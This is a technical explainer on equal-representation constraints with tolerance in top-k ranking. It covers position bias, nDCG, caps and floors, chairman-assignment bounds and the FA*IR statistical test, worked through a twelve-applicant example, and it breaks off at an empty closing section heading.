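# Equal-representation constraints with additive slack in top-k ranking

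## Ranked lists, groups and utility

An equal-representation constraint requires each group of people or things in a ranked list to hold about the same number of the top places. Additive slack, or tolerance, is the number of places by which a group's count may differ from an exact equal share. These constraints are part of the study of fairness in ranking, a branch of computer science that grew quickly from about 2017. Its researchers work on search engines, hiring software and university admissions, where a computer puts candidates in order and a person then reads the list from the top.

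A ranking starts from a pool of items, such as web pages, products or people. Each item has a score, a number that represents its quality or how well it fits a request. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes two ways to get a score. A person can write a formula, as when an admissions officer adds a school grade to two test results, or a model can learn from past cases to predict the score. Sorting the pool from the highest score to the lowest gives the ranking. Its first k places are the top-k list, the part that a person sees or acts on. A prefix is the first i places of the list, for any i from 1 to k, so a list of six places has six prefixes.

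A protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, divides the pool into groups. In this example, twelve people apply for a job, six from group A and six from group B, and the recruiter's screen has room for six names. Group A's scores are 100, 95, 92, 88, 80 and 74, and group B's are 90, 83, 78, 70, 60 and 50. Sorting by score gives the order A A A B A B, with four places for A and two for B. Counting each group's members in every prefix of the list gives more information than the total. A recruiter who stops after three names sees nobody from group B, although B's best applicant scores only two points less than the A applicant in third place.

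### Why a low place can amount to exclusion

An item gains little from being on a ranked list if nobody reads far enough to see it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. Across 29 usable recordings, the students looked most at the first two results, and about equally often at each. Attention fell faster after the second result, dropped again around the sixth or seventh, where most of the students had to scroll, and dropped sharply after the tenth, where the page ended.

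Readers who cared only about quality would still produce some of this pattern if the list were in order of quality. The researchers therefore ran a second phase in which they secretly reversed Google's order for some students. The average rank of the result a student clicked rose from 2.66 to 4.03. If the students had kept choosing the same results on a page of ten, the average would have risen to about 8.3. Each group had only five or six students, but the difference was statistically significant and suggests that students strongly favoured results near the top of the page because of their position. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* found that when the wanted result was low on the first page, people searched for longer and found it less often, partly because they rarely looked at the lower results.

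Recruiters may read further down a list than people looking up a fact. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, had 142 online workers choose one or three applicants from lists of ten or twenty. If order made no difference, half of the choices would fall in the lower half of the list. Only 18 per cent did when the applicants differed widely in fitness for the job, but some of those lists put the fitter applicants higher, so the effects of merit and position are hard to separate. The pools of similar applicants are better evidence about position, and 31 per cent of the choices there came from the lower half. The team also interviewed twelve people with recruiting experience. Five stressed the influence of the top places, and four said that neither the order nor the applicants' demographics would affect their choice.

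Data from a working platform show a similar pattern. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a site for spot work (single short jobs), the chance of a user marking a listing as a favourite fell by about ten percentage points between position 1 and position 16. The platform had not randomised the order within the list, so the drop may simply reflect better listings being placed higher.

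Together, the studies support the claim that people choose from the top of a list more often than quality alone would lead them to. A group whose members are all ranked 15 to 20 is on the list but largely overlooked, and anyone ranked below place k is excluded entirely. But a high place does not guarantee a good outcome. When Fabris and colleagues used an order that favoured European applicants, the shortlisting rate of non-Europeans was about 22 per cent lower than that of Europeans. The mirror-image order, which favoured non-Europeans, produced nearly equal rates, with no lead for non-Europeans.

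### Position weights, DCG and nDCG

To compare lists, analysts give each place a position weight that reflects the fall in attention down the list. The usual weight for place j is 1/log2(j + 1), so the first place has weight 1/log2(2) = 1 and the third has weight 1/log2(4) = 0.5. Here are the weights for the six places of the example, with the list in score order.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
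|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position weight | 1 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.356 |
| Group | A | A | A | B | A | B |
| Score | 100 | 95 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 83 |

The utility of a list is the sum, over its places, of weight times score. Its name in information retrieval, the study of search systems, is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

DCG@k = Σ y(j) / log2(j + 1), for j = 1, …, k

Here y(j) is the score of the item at place j. Normalised DCG (nDCG) is DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible list, and lies between 0 and 1.

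An example from Zehlike and colleagues shows how DCG, which weights scores by position, differs from a plain sum of scores. Eight students, four men and four women, apply to a university, and the top four will get an interview. In score order, the top four are a man with 14 points, a man with 12, a woman with 11 and a man with 10. Their scores add up to 47, and the DCG is 31.4. If the admissions officer replaces the last man with the next woman, who has 8 points, the list has two men and two women. The plain sum falls to 45 and the DCG to 30.5, for an nDCG of 0.973. Men still hold the first two places, so the officer may also move the first woman up to second place. The plain sum stays at 45 because the same four people are on the list, but the DCG depends on their order and falls to 30.4, for an nDCG of 0.968.

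Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, discount lower-ranked documents because users are less likely to examine them. They wanted the weight to fall slowly, since some users keep reading, and thought dividing by the rank itself was too steep. Their formula divides by log2(j) from the second place on, which leaves the first two places at full weight. The usual weight is now 1/log2(j + 1), while Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, use 1/(log2(j) + 1). The second place is therefore worth 1, 0.631 or 0.5 under these three formulas, and nDCG figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same weights.

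These curves do not measure attention. The Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally often, and their attention dropped sharply at the edge of the screen, where the formula declines smoothly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, observed that nobody had offered a sound theoretical reason for using the logarithm beyond its smooth decline. They supplied a partial one by showing that, with logarithmic weights, nDCG reliably distinguishes two substantially different ranking methods once there are enough items. They also proved that the full-list nDCG of every ranking method, even a poor one, tends to 1 as the number of items grows without limit.

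An nDCG close to 1 over a long list is weak evidence that the top is in good order. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) tested a method for making rankings fairer. The method kept nDCG at 0.98 or higher over the full lists on every dataset, but nDCG over the first ten places ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. For a top-k list, the sensible measure is nDCG@k, which gives zero weight to every place after k.

Measured utility also depends on which list is taken as ideal. *Fair Bubble Sort*, like much work on fair ranking, treats an item's original score as its true worth. The list sorted by score therefore has an nDCG of 1 by definition, the maximum, and a loss of utility means a departure from the original scores. If those scores understate the quality of one group, a list with a lower nDCG may be better.

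### Equal and proportional representation

Fair representation can mean either equal or proportional representation. Equal representation gives each of g groups 1/g of the places, whatever its share of the pool, while proportional representation gives each group the same share of the places as it has of the pool. If 80 of 100 applicants belong to group A and 20 to group B, a ten-place list would have five from each group under equal representation, or eight from A and two from B under proportional representation.

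The two targets give individual applicants very different chances. Under the proportional target, one in ten members of each group gets a place. Under the equal target, one in sixteen from group A and one in four from group B do. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, describe the proportional reading as the common one. One of their measures, statistical parity, is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. It is zero for the list with eight from A and two from B, and 0.1875 in favour of B for the list with five from each, so the equal list is unfair to A by this measure.

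Choosing between the targets requires a value judgment, not just arithmetic. Someone who thinks every applicant should have the same chance has reason to choose the proportional target, while someone who thinks the pool is lopsided for bad reasons, or that each group should be equally visible to the reader, has reason to choose the equal one. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), which describes such a system built at LinkedIn, leaves the choice open, allowing the desired shares to come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment.

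A proportional target also requires choosing which pool to count. In one example from Geyik and colleagues, 32,000 men and 48,000 women are qualified for a search, so the target is 40 per cent men and 60 per cent women. Counting all adults, or only those who applied, could give different percentages. The equal target depends only on the number of groups. In the running example, both targets give each group three places because the groups are the same size. If another forty people from group A applied, all scoring below 50, the proportional target would change to roughly five places for A and one for B, while the equal target would stay at three each.

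Equal representation is sometimes impossible. If a pool has only 20 members of group B, they cannot fill half of a list longer than 40 places. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022), which expresses representation targets as lower and upper bounds on a group's places, notes that an algorithm must report when exact compliance is impossible. A much more common obstacle is an odd number of places. *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (2023) gives an example with sixteen students, eight from each of two schools, and a top five. Each school's exact share is two and a half places, which the example rounds to two. Every list of two or more places has a prefix of odd length, so a rule that requires two groups to be equal in every prefix must allow some slack.

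### Where re-ranking sits

Google's *Recommendation systems overview* divides large recommendation systems into three stages. Candidate generation narrows a huge collection to a smaller pool, on YouTube from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Scoring then orders that pool with a more precise model and picks the ten or so items to show. Re-ranking, the last stage before display, removes items the user has disliked and adjusts the order for other considerations that the score leaves out, such as freshness and fairness.

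A designer could instead try to build fairness into the scores. Zehlike and colleagues see a clear advantage in re-ranking because it guarantees a group its share of the places in each list, whereas training a model for fairness offers no such guarantee for new pools. They add that re-ranking may invite a legal challenge because it intervenes so close to the decision.

Singh and colleagues found a deeper problem with ranking by scores. If all members of group A are equally good and all members of group B are equally good, a scoring function must give every member of a group the same score. Sorting then places one group entirely ahead of the other, and no choice of scores will make them alternate. Using pools like this, they proved that scoring cannot always reach the best balance of utility and fairness, even with unlimited data and scores that include a random element. Their measure of unfairness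 compares the weighted relevance each group receives per member, rather than the number of places it gets. The same reasoning applies to the number of places, because a score is assigned to a single item while a group's count depends on the whole list.

Unlike scoring, re-ranking requires the group label of every item when the system builds the list. Geyik and colleagues assume that each candidate has exactly one value of the protected attribute. To handle sex and age together, they treat each combination as a separate group. In the running example, the labels are the letters A and B beside the scores. Without labels, a re-ranker can only order items by score, and if the labels are wrong, it can produce a list that is balanced according to the labels but not according to the items' true groups.

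## Equal representation within a tolerance

Once every item has a group label, checking a list for equal representation is a matter of counting. Let c(i) be the number of places that a group holds among the first i. With g groups, an exact equal share of those places is i/g. A list meets the constraint with count tolerance s if

|c(i) − i/g| ≤ s, for every group and for every i from 1 to k.

The vertical bars denote the absolute difference, so a group can break the rule by holding too many places as well as too few. With three groups and s = 1, each group's equal share of the first nine places is three, and any count from two to four is acceptable. Here s is the same for every prefix length i, though a designer may let it grow with i.

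For two groups, it is easier to compare the counts with each other than with i/2. The counts add up to i, so if group A has x places more than i/2, group B has x fewer, and the gap between them is 2x. Keeping both counts within s of i/2 therefore means keeping the gap within d = 2s. The gap is odd when i is odd and even when i is even, so raising d from 1 to 2 only affects even lengths, where it allows a gap of 2 instead of requiring equal counts.

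In the running example, the list in score order is A A A B A B. Its gaps are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, so it meets the constraint with d = 3 (s = 1.5) but not with d = 2. The table compares this list with two others and gives the most places one group may hold under each tolerance.

| Prefix length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in A A A B A B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gap in A A A B B B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
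| Gap in A B A B A B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Most places for one group, d = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Most places for one group, d = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Most places for one group, d = 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Of the 64 ways to assign six places to two groups, 8 satisfy the constraint with d = 1, 36 with d = 2 and 48 with d = 3.

### One cut-off or every prefix

A designer who cares only about who is on the list can apply the constraint at place k and ignore the shorter prefixes. The list A A A B B B passes that test, with a gap of 0 at place six. It fails a rule that covers every prefix with a tolerance below 3, because the gap at place three is 3.

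Whether the constraint should apply only to the whole list or at every length depends on how people use the list. *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* describes a ranking of ten scholarship students in which the five with urban addresses come ahead of the five with rural ones. The list looks fair if the committee only wants to choose ten students, but it is clearly unfair if a higher place brings a larger award. Geyik and colleagues want LinkedIn's lists to meet their targets at every length because showing a candidate earlier or later can significantly affect how the user responds.

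Random ordering is another way to deal with the weakness of a single cut-off. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* points out that a method can give a group its full number of places and still put its members at the bottom every time. The paper proposes fixing how many places each group gets and then drawing the order of the groups at random. With three places each for A and B, each group has an even chance of holding any given place. This protects the groups on average over many lists, but a single list can still be lopsided. Of the 20 equally likely orders, only 8 keep the gap within 1 throughout, and two (A A A B B B and B B B A A A) reach a gap of 3. A recruiter who sees one list gets no benefit from the average, so the remaining definitions here apply to each list separately.

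### Caps and floors

A group can hold only a whole number of places, so most papers replace the tolerance with a cap and a floor, the largest and smallest counts allowed. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, set out the general form, in which the designer supplies a cap and a floor for every group at every prefix and the list must satisfy them all. Equal representation with tolerance s is the special case where the cap is i/g + s rounded down and the floor is i/g − s rounded up, or zero if that is negative.

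Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, whose main subject is group labels known only as probabilities, write equal representation more briefly. They set no floor and no explicit tolerance, only a cap of i/g rounded up, written ⌈i/g⌉. For two groups this is the same rule as d = 1:

- At an even length, neither group may hold more than i/2 places. The counts add up to i, so each group holds exactly i/2 and the gap is 0.
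- At an odd length, neither group may hold more than (i + 1)/2. The other group then has at least (i − 1)/2, so the gap is exactly 1.

With more than two groups, the rounded cap still makes a separate floor unnecessary, provided it applies at every prefix. With three groups, for example, the caps add up to exactly i at lengths 3, 6 and 9, so every group must hold exactly its share there. Between those lengths a group's count can only stay the same or rise, so it never falls below i/3 rounded down. The rule therefore divides the list into consecutive blocks of g places, each with one member of every group. In the running example, places 1 and 2 need one A and one B, as do places 3 and 4 and places 5 and 6. Each pair has two possible orders, which gives the 8 lists counted above.

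This shortcut depends on the shares being equal. If the target is half the places for one group and a quarter for each of two others, every group's rounded cap at length 2 is one place. A list may then open with one member of each smaller group and nobody from the largest, although the largest group's exact share is one place. A designer with unequal targets therefore has to state the floors as well.

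Geyik and colleagues set both a floor and a cap, requiring each group's count at every list length to lie between its exact share rounded down and rounded up. They regard the floor as more important because it guarantees a minimum, while the cap prevents one group's advantage from harming the others. When shares are equal, the floors alone almost imply the caps, but a list can still exceed a cap near its end. For example, with three groups and five places, a list can start with one member of each group and then add two more from group A. This list satisfies every floor, but its final counts are 3, 1 and 1, and the cap at length 5 is two.

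Geyik and colleagues measure how far a list fails by counting the prefixes in which some group is below its floor. With equal targets, the score-ordered list fails at five of its six prefixes, and A A A B B B fails at three. Both lists have the same largest gap, 3, so the largest gap alone would not show that the second list recovers sooner. But the count of failing prefixes treats a shortfall of one place and a shortfall of ten alike.

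### The smallest feasible tolerance

The first place in any list goes to a single group, which then has one place when its equal share is 1/g, a difference of 1 − 1/g. The tolerance must therefore be at least 1/2 for two groups, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four.

Taking the groups in turn achieves this minimum. After q full rounds and r places of the next, i = qg + r and each group's exact share is q + r/g. If r is 0, every group has exactly its share. Otherwise, the r groups that have had their turn in the new round hold q + 1 places, which is 1 − r/g too many, and the other groups hold q, which is r/g too few. Since r is between 1 and g − 1, neither difference exceeds 1 − 1/g.

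At this minimum, the tolerance and the rounded cap are the same rule for any number of groups. A whole number that differs from i/g by less than 1 must be i/g rounded up or down, so any s from 1 − 1/g up to, but not including, 1 permits the same lists. At s = 1 the constraint loosens only at lengths divisible by g, where a group may be one place above or below its share. A cap of ⌈i/g⌉ is therefore the strictest equal-representation constraint that any list can satisfy, even if the paper using it never mentions a tolerance.

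Unequal shares make the problem harder. Mathematicians call it the chairman assignment problem, in which a union of states chooses a chairman every year and each state's total so far should stay in proportion to its weight. *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's solution of the chairman assignment problem* (Berthé, Carton and colleagues, 2024) traces the question to Harald Niederreiter, who showed in 1972 that with g states the totals can always stay within g − 1 of their targets. Robert Tijdeman reduced this bound to 1 in 1973, and in the same year Meijer found the smallest tolerance that works for any shares, 1 − 1/(2g − 2).

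| Number of groups | Smallest tolerance, equal shares | Tolerance sufficient for any shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.875 |

When the targets are unequal, the first place alone no longer determines the smallest achievable tolerance, as an example with three states shows. Their targets are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 of a chairman in the first year, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the second. Choosing either of the first two states in the first year puts it 3/4 above its target. Choosing the third state avoids that, but after two years the first two states are each owed 3/4 of a chairman, and only one of them can have the second year, so the other ends up 3/4 short.

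Every value in the last column is below 1, and a count less than one place from its target must be that target rounded up or down. So for any fixed set of shares, some order of the groups meets both of LinkedIn's conditions at every length, as long as the pool has enough members of each group.

The result also extends to places with different weights. Liu and Reis (2025), in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, proved that when each year has its own weight, the same bound holds if multiplied by the largest weight. The largest position weight is 1, at the top of the list. A designer can therefore always order the groups so that each group's exposure, the sum of the position weights of its places, stays less than 1 away from an equal share in every prefix.

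Factory planners face the same constraint. In *Facts and questions about the maximum deviation just-in-time scheduling problem*, Brauner and Crama (2001) consider an assembly line that makes several types of part, one at a time, and tries to keep the output of each type in its ideal proportion throughout. This was a main aim of Toyota's production system. Brauner and Crama note that perfect balance is unattainable, but prove that some schedule always keeps the count of every type less than one unit from its ideal. In one of their cases, with orders for 3, 3 and 1 units of three types, the first unit forces a deviation of at least 4/7, but the best schedule has a maximum deviation of 5/7.

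Their work also gives another way to state the tolerance, as a range of places in which each member of a group must appear. For two groups with gap tolerance d, a group's jth member can appear no earlier than place 2j − d and no later than place 2j − 1 + d. With d = 1, the first member must be in place 1 or 2, the second in place 3 or 4, and so on. A group's first member must appear by place d + 1. In the score-ordered list of the running example, the first B is in fourth place, so the list needs d = 3. This version may be the easiest to explain to someone who has to choose a tolerance, because d is the largest number of people a reader can see at the top of the list before reaching someone from each group.

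### The limit set by the pool

These results assume that no group runs out of members. Let m be the number of members in the smallest group. At length k that group needs at least k/g − s places and can fill at most m, so

k ≤ g(m + s).

With two groups and 20 members in group B, a tolerance of 1/2 allows a list of up to 41 places, and a tolerance of 5 allows up to 50. The formula also gives the tolerance needed for a fixed list length. If only two people from group B had applied in the running example, a list of six would need s = 1, or d = 2. The list A B A B A A meets that tolerance because its gap stays at 0 or 1 until the last place, where it reaches 2.

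The formula gives an upper limit on the list's length, which a list can reach when the other groups have plenty of members. If two groups are small, the true limit can be lower. For example, with three groups of 100, 2 and 2 members and s = 1, the formula allows nine places. At length 9, the large group may hold at most four places and the small groups can fill only two each, for a total of eight. At length 8, the large group's cap is three, so the total is seven. The longest possible list has seven places.

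*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) gives conditions that cover all such cases for a rule that applies only at place k. No floor may exceed the size of its group. The floors must add up to no more than k, and the caps must add up to at least k after any cap larger than its group is reduced to the group's size. In the example with nine places, the caps of four, two and two fail the last condition.

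Celis and colleagues give a sufficient condition for meeting caps at every prefix, which they call abundance of items. At each place, the pool must contain at least as many eligible items as the whole list has places, where an item is eligible if the caps of all its groups rise at that place. They argue that this is almost never a problem in practice, since a search engine has far more pages than places on the screen. But the rounded cap for two groups fails the condition however large the pool is, because its values are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and do not rise at even places. Lists that meet the cap clearly exist, so a designer who wants equal representation should check the supply directly rather than rely on this condition.

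All of this assumes that each item belongs to only one group. If an item can belong to several groups, such as women, people over 50 and members of an ethnic minority, each with its own bounds, even checking whether a suitable list exists may be hard. Celis and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard when an item can belong to three or more groups, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

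When a group runs out of candidates, a system has to widen the tolerance, shorten the list or break the rule. Geyik and colleagues assume in their algorithms that every group has enough candidates, but they acknowledge that this may not always be true. They suggest that a system could then choose someone from the next-best group. A recruiter would still get a full list, but it could fall outside the tolerance, so the system should record when this happens.

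### Other names for the same rule

*Fair Rank Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2023), which studies how to combine several rankings into one, uses different notation. In its (α, β)-k-fair ranking, each group has a lower share α and an upper share β, and its count among the first k places must lie between αk rounded down and βk rounded up. For g groups, setting both shares to 1/g gives equal representation at a single cut-off, with rounding as the only slack. Shares of 0.4 and 0.6 allow two or three places out of five and 20 to 30 out of fifty, so the slack grows with k instead of staying a fixed number of places.

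The strict version of the definition applies the same bounds to every prefix of length k or more, so k is now the shortest constrained length rather than the only one. When k = 1 and both shares equal 1/g, the strict version applies the rounded cap-and-floor rule at every prefix, and is therefore the equal-representation constraint with the smallest feasible tolerance.

A block version checks only lengths that are multiples of a chosen number b and requires the shares to hold there without rounding. With two groups, the gap can reach b/2 inside a block but must return to 0 by the end of the block, so b acts as a tolerance. With b = 2, the list must be balanced after every second place, which is the same as d = 1 for a list of even length. With b = 4 it may open A A B B, and with b = 6 it may open A A A B B B. Readers need to know b before drawing any conclusion about the top places of a block-fair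 list.

Bounds on blocks and bounds on prefixes are nevertheless closely related. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) proves that, for any prefix bounds that some list can meet, there are bounds on separate blocks such that every list meeting the block bounds breaks the prefix bounds by at most one item at any position.

Researchers also call such rules proportionate fairness, or p-fairness. *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint* (2025) traces that name to a 1996 paper by Baruah and colleagues, and its first use in combining rankings to Wei and colleagues in 2022. Wei and colleagues set both bounds to each group's share of the pool, so their rule matches equal representation only when the groups are the same size, as in the running example.

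The widely used method in *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and Bonchi, 2017) also checks every prefix, but it has a different kind of slack. It sets only a minimum share for the protected group and uses a statistical test to decide whether a shortfall is too large to be due to chance. Because it sets no maximum share, a list made up entirely of protected-group members would pass, but the same list would fail an equal-representation rule with a small tolerance.

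Lists with ties need a further adjustment, because tied items have no order among themselves and some prefixes do not exist. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) treats each set of tied items as a bucket and applies the bounds to the first bucket, then to the first two together, and so on. If the first two buckets contain three items and the target is half, the exact share is 1.5 and the rule accepts one or two. The bounds have to be cumulative because separate bounds for each bucket might not constrain the order of the groups. For example, if every bucket holds a single item, rounding a target of one half allows either group in each bucket, so a list could place one whole group last.

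Aledo and colleagues also require the bounds to agree with the make-up of the pool at the final prefix, which contains every item. If 80 of 100 applicants belong to group A, the complete ranking cannot meet a target of half the places, so a designer has to limit the rule to the upper part of the list.

Ties also weaken the constraint, because it applies only where a bucket ends. A single bucket with three members of A and three of B is balanced, but if a recruiter's screen lists the six names one below another, the software must break the tie, and it could put all three members of A first without contradicting the ranking. A system that displays tied items in sequence should therefore apply the constraint to the displayed order.

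## Counts, proportions, ratios and tests as tolerances

A tolerance of one place is a quarter of a four-place list but a hundredth of a hundred-place list, so a designer has to decide how the tolerance should change with length. The simplest choice is a fixed number of places. With two groups and a count tolerance of s = 2, each group may hold 3 to 7 of the first ten places and 48 to 52 of the first hundred. A proportion tolerance e grows with the list, since over the first i places it equals a count tolerance of e times i. With e = 0.1, each group may hold 4 to 6 of the first ten places and 40 to 60 of the first hundred. The proportion tolerance is therefore stricter than the count tolerance near the top and looser further down, and the two agree at place 20, where both allow each group 8 to 12 places.

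The type of tolerance matters only if the rule covers lists of several lengths. At a single cut-off, any type converts into any other, so s = 1 and e = 0.1 are the same rule for a list of ten. They become different rules when applied at every prefix, or when a system uses the same setting for searches that return ten names and searches that return a hundred.

### Proportions and ratios

A fixed tolerance on proportions can be impossible to meet at the top of the list. With e = 0.1, a group's count must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 at length 1, and between 1.2 and 1.8 at length 3. Neither range contains a whole number, so no list can comply. An odd length needs a count tolerance of at least 1/2, which e = 0.1 first gives at length 5.

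A designer could start the rule at place 5, but a list may then begin A A A B B. The designer could also round the cap up and the floor down, as Aledo and colleagues do with their bounds. This makes every length feasible, but it also loosens the rule at lengths that were already feasible. At length 11, the exact range is 4.4 to 6.6, which permits 5 or 6 places, while the rounded range permits 4 to 7. A cleaner fix is to set the tolerance to half a place or e times i, whichever is larger. The strictest rule, d = 1, then applies to the first four places, and the proportional tolerance applies from place 5.

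A ratio tolerance r caps each group at (1 + r) times its equal share. For two groups, the cap is (1 + r) × i/2, or i/2 + (r/2) × i. The proportion rule caps each group at i/2 + e × i, so the caps are identical when r = 2e. The floors are then identical too, because the two groups together fill all i places. With 100 places, r = 0.2 and e = 0.1 both require each group to hold between 40 and 60.

With more than two groups, a cap on one group no longer fixes a floor for another. Suppose four groups share a hundred places, so an equal share is 25. A proportion tolerance of 0.1 allows each group 15 to 35 places. A ratio tolerance of r = 0.2 caps each group at 30, and if three groups reach the cap, the fourth gets only 10. Raising r to 0.4 gives the same cap of 35 as the proportion tolerance, but three groups can then fill the whole list. In general, a ratio cap guarantees a group no places once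 r reaches 1/(g − 1), which is 1 for two groups, 1/2 for three and 1/3 for four. A designer who uses a ratio with several groups should add a separate floor.

### Additive and multiplicative slack

In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) train yes-or-no classifiers while keeping rates, such as the share of yes answers in a group, within set bounds. They recommend always allowing some slack, because otherwise there may be no solution. Additive slack lets two rates differ by a fixed amount, while multiplicative slack keeps one rate within a fixed multiple of the other. In their experience, additive slack is more likely to produce reasonable solutions for many constraints.

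Their reason is that a model can sometimes loosen a multiplicative constraint by getting worse. In their example, no group's false positive rate (the share of true "no" cases that the model answers with "yes") may exceed 125 per cent of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 4 per cent, a group's rate may reach 5 per cent. If the model makes more mistakes and the overall rate rises to 8 per cent, the group's limit rises to 10 per cent. The constraint therefore creates an incentive to raise everyone's error rate during training. An additive slack of one percentage point removes this incentive, because the permitted difference stays at one point however many mistakes the model makes.

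*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) also uses additive slack in constrained training. It applies the slack to demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give each answer equally often in every group. An answer's rate inside a group may exceed its rate outside the group by at most the slack.

The argument applies only partly to ranking. The danger arises because the model controls the number that the slack multiplies. In a top-k list, the ratio cap multiplies i/g, which reordering cannot change, so the incentive does not exist when the list length is fixed. It returns if the system chooses the length, because a multiplicative rule allows larger gaps on longer lists. It also returns if the rule compares selection rates by ratio, as the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidance does. If each group has 100 applicants and the lower selection rate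 must be at least four-fifths of the higher, a shortlist of 18 can split 10 to 8 and a shortlist of 90 can split 50 to 40, so the allowed gap grows from two people to ten.

### The FA\*IR test

FA\*IR replaces the chosen number of places with a probability. Zehlike and colleagues start from a minimum proportion p for the protected group. p must come from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. One of their examples is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's goal that people with disabilities make up 12 per cent of workers in federal agencies. For equal representation of two groups, p is 0.5.

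The real list is compared with a null model, an imaginary fair process that fills each place by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the coin lands heads, the place goes to the best remaining protected candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the best remaining candidate from the other group. The number of protected candidates in the first i places then follows the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of heads in i tosses.

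The test calculates the probability that the coin would produce the protected group's actual count in the first i places or a lower one. The list fails if this probability is at most a chosen significance level α. With p = 0.5 and ten places, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of heads and tails. Of these, 56 have two heads or fewer (5.5 per cent), and 176 have three or fewer (17.2 per cent). With α = 0.1, the list therefore needs at least three protected candidates to pass. At a hundred places, the chance of 43 heads or fewer is 9.7 per cent and the chance of 44 or fewer is 13.6 per cent, so the minimum is 44.

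Since the minimum depends only on i, p and α, a system can calculate the whole table in advance. These are the values for α = 0.1.

| Prefix length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum, p = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the table with searches on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. The top ten for "economist" was one woman followed by nine men. This ranking fails even with p = 0.4, because the table requires two women by place 9. The top ten for "market research analyst" had eight women and two men. With men as the protected group, this ranking passes with p = 0.4 and fails with p = 0.5.

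In the running example, the score-ordered list A A A B A B passes FA\*IR with B as the protected group and p = 0.5, since the first B is at place 4, the latest place allowed. A gap tolerance of d = 3 also requires the first B by place 4, but it requires the second, third and fourth by places 6, 8 and 10. FA\*IR requires them only by places 7, 9 and 12.

### Correcting for many prefixes

Testing every prefix gives a fair list many chances to fail. With p = 0.5, the minimum rises at places 4, 7 and 9 of the first ten, so a list can first fail only at those places. A fair coin gives four tails in a row with probability 1/16, and these lists fail at place 4. Another 1/32 of lists first fail at place 7, and 9/256 at place 9. The total is 33/256, or about 13 per cent, although each separate test has an error rate of at most 10 per cent. The total keeps rising for longer lists.

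FA\*IR therefore tests each prefix at a smaller significance level, α_c, chosen so that the chance of failing anywhere on the list is α. The calculation groups the places between one rise of the minimum and the next, as in the example, and tracks the probability of each count among the lists that have passed so far. A search then finds the α_c that gives an overall failure probability of α. Šidák's correction, a standard formula for independent tests, would set α_c at about 0.001 for a hundred prefixes. But the prefixes overlap, so a list that passes at place 50 is likely to pass at place 51, and the right value for a hundred places and p = 0.5 is 0.0207, about twenty times larger. For some short lists with a small p, no α_c gives an overall rate of exactly 0.1, because the minimum counts can change only by whole numbers.

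The correction has an odd side effect at the top of the list. The table below gives the minimum counts that follow from the published values of α_c, with p = 0.5 and an overall α of 0.1.

| Length of list tested | Level at each prefix | First protected candidate by place | Minimum in first 10 | Minimum in first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.0207 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
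| 1,000 | 0.0096 | 7 | 1 | 38 |

The correction guarantees at least two protected candidates in the first ten places when the system ranks a hundred people, but only one when it ranks a thousand. A recruiter who reads only ten names therefore gets a weaker guarantee because of names they never see. A designer who uses the correction should set k to the number of places that people read.

### Small pools and unequal targets

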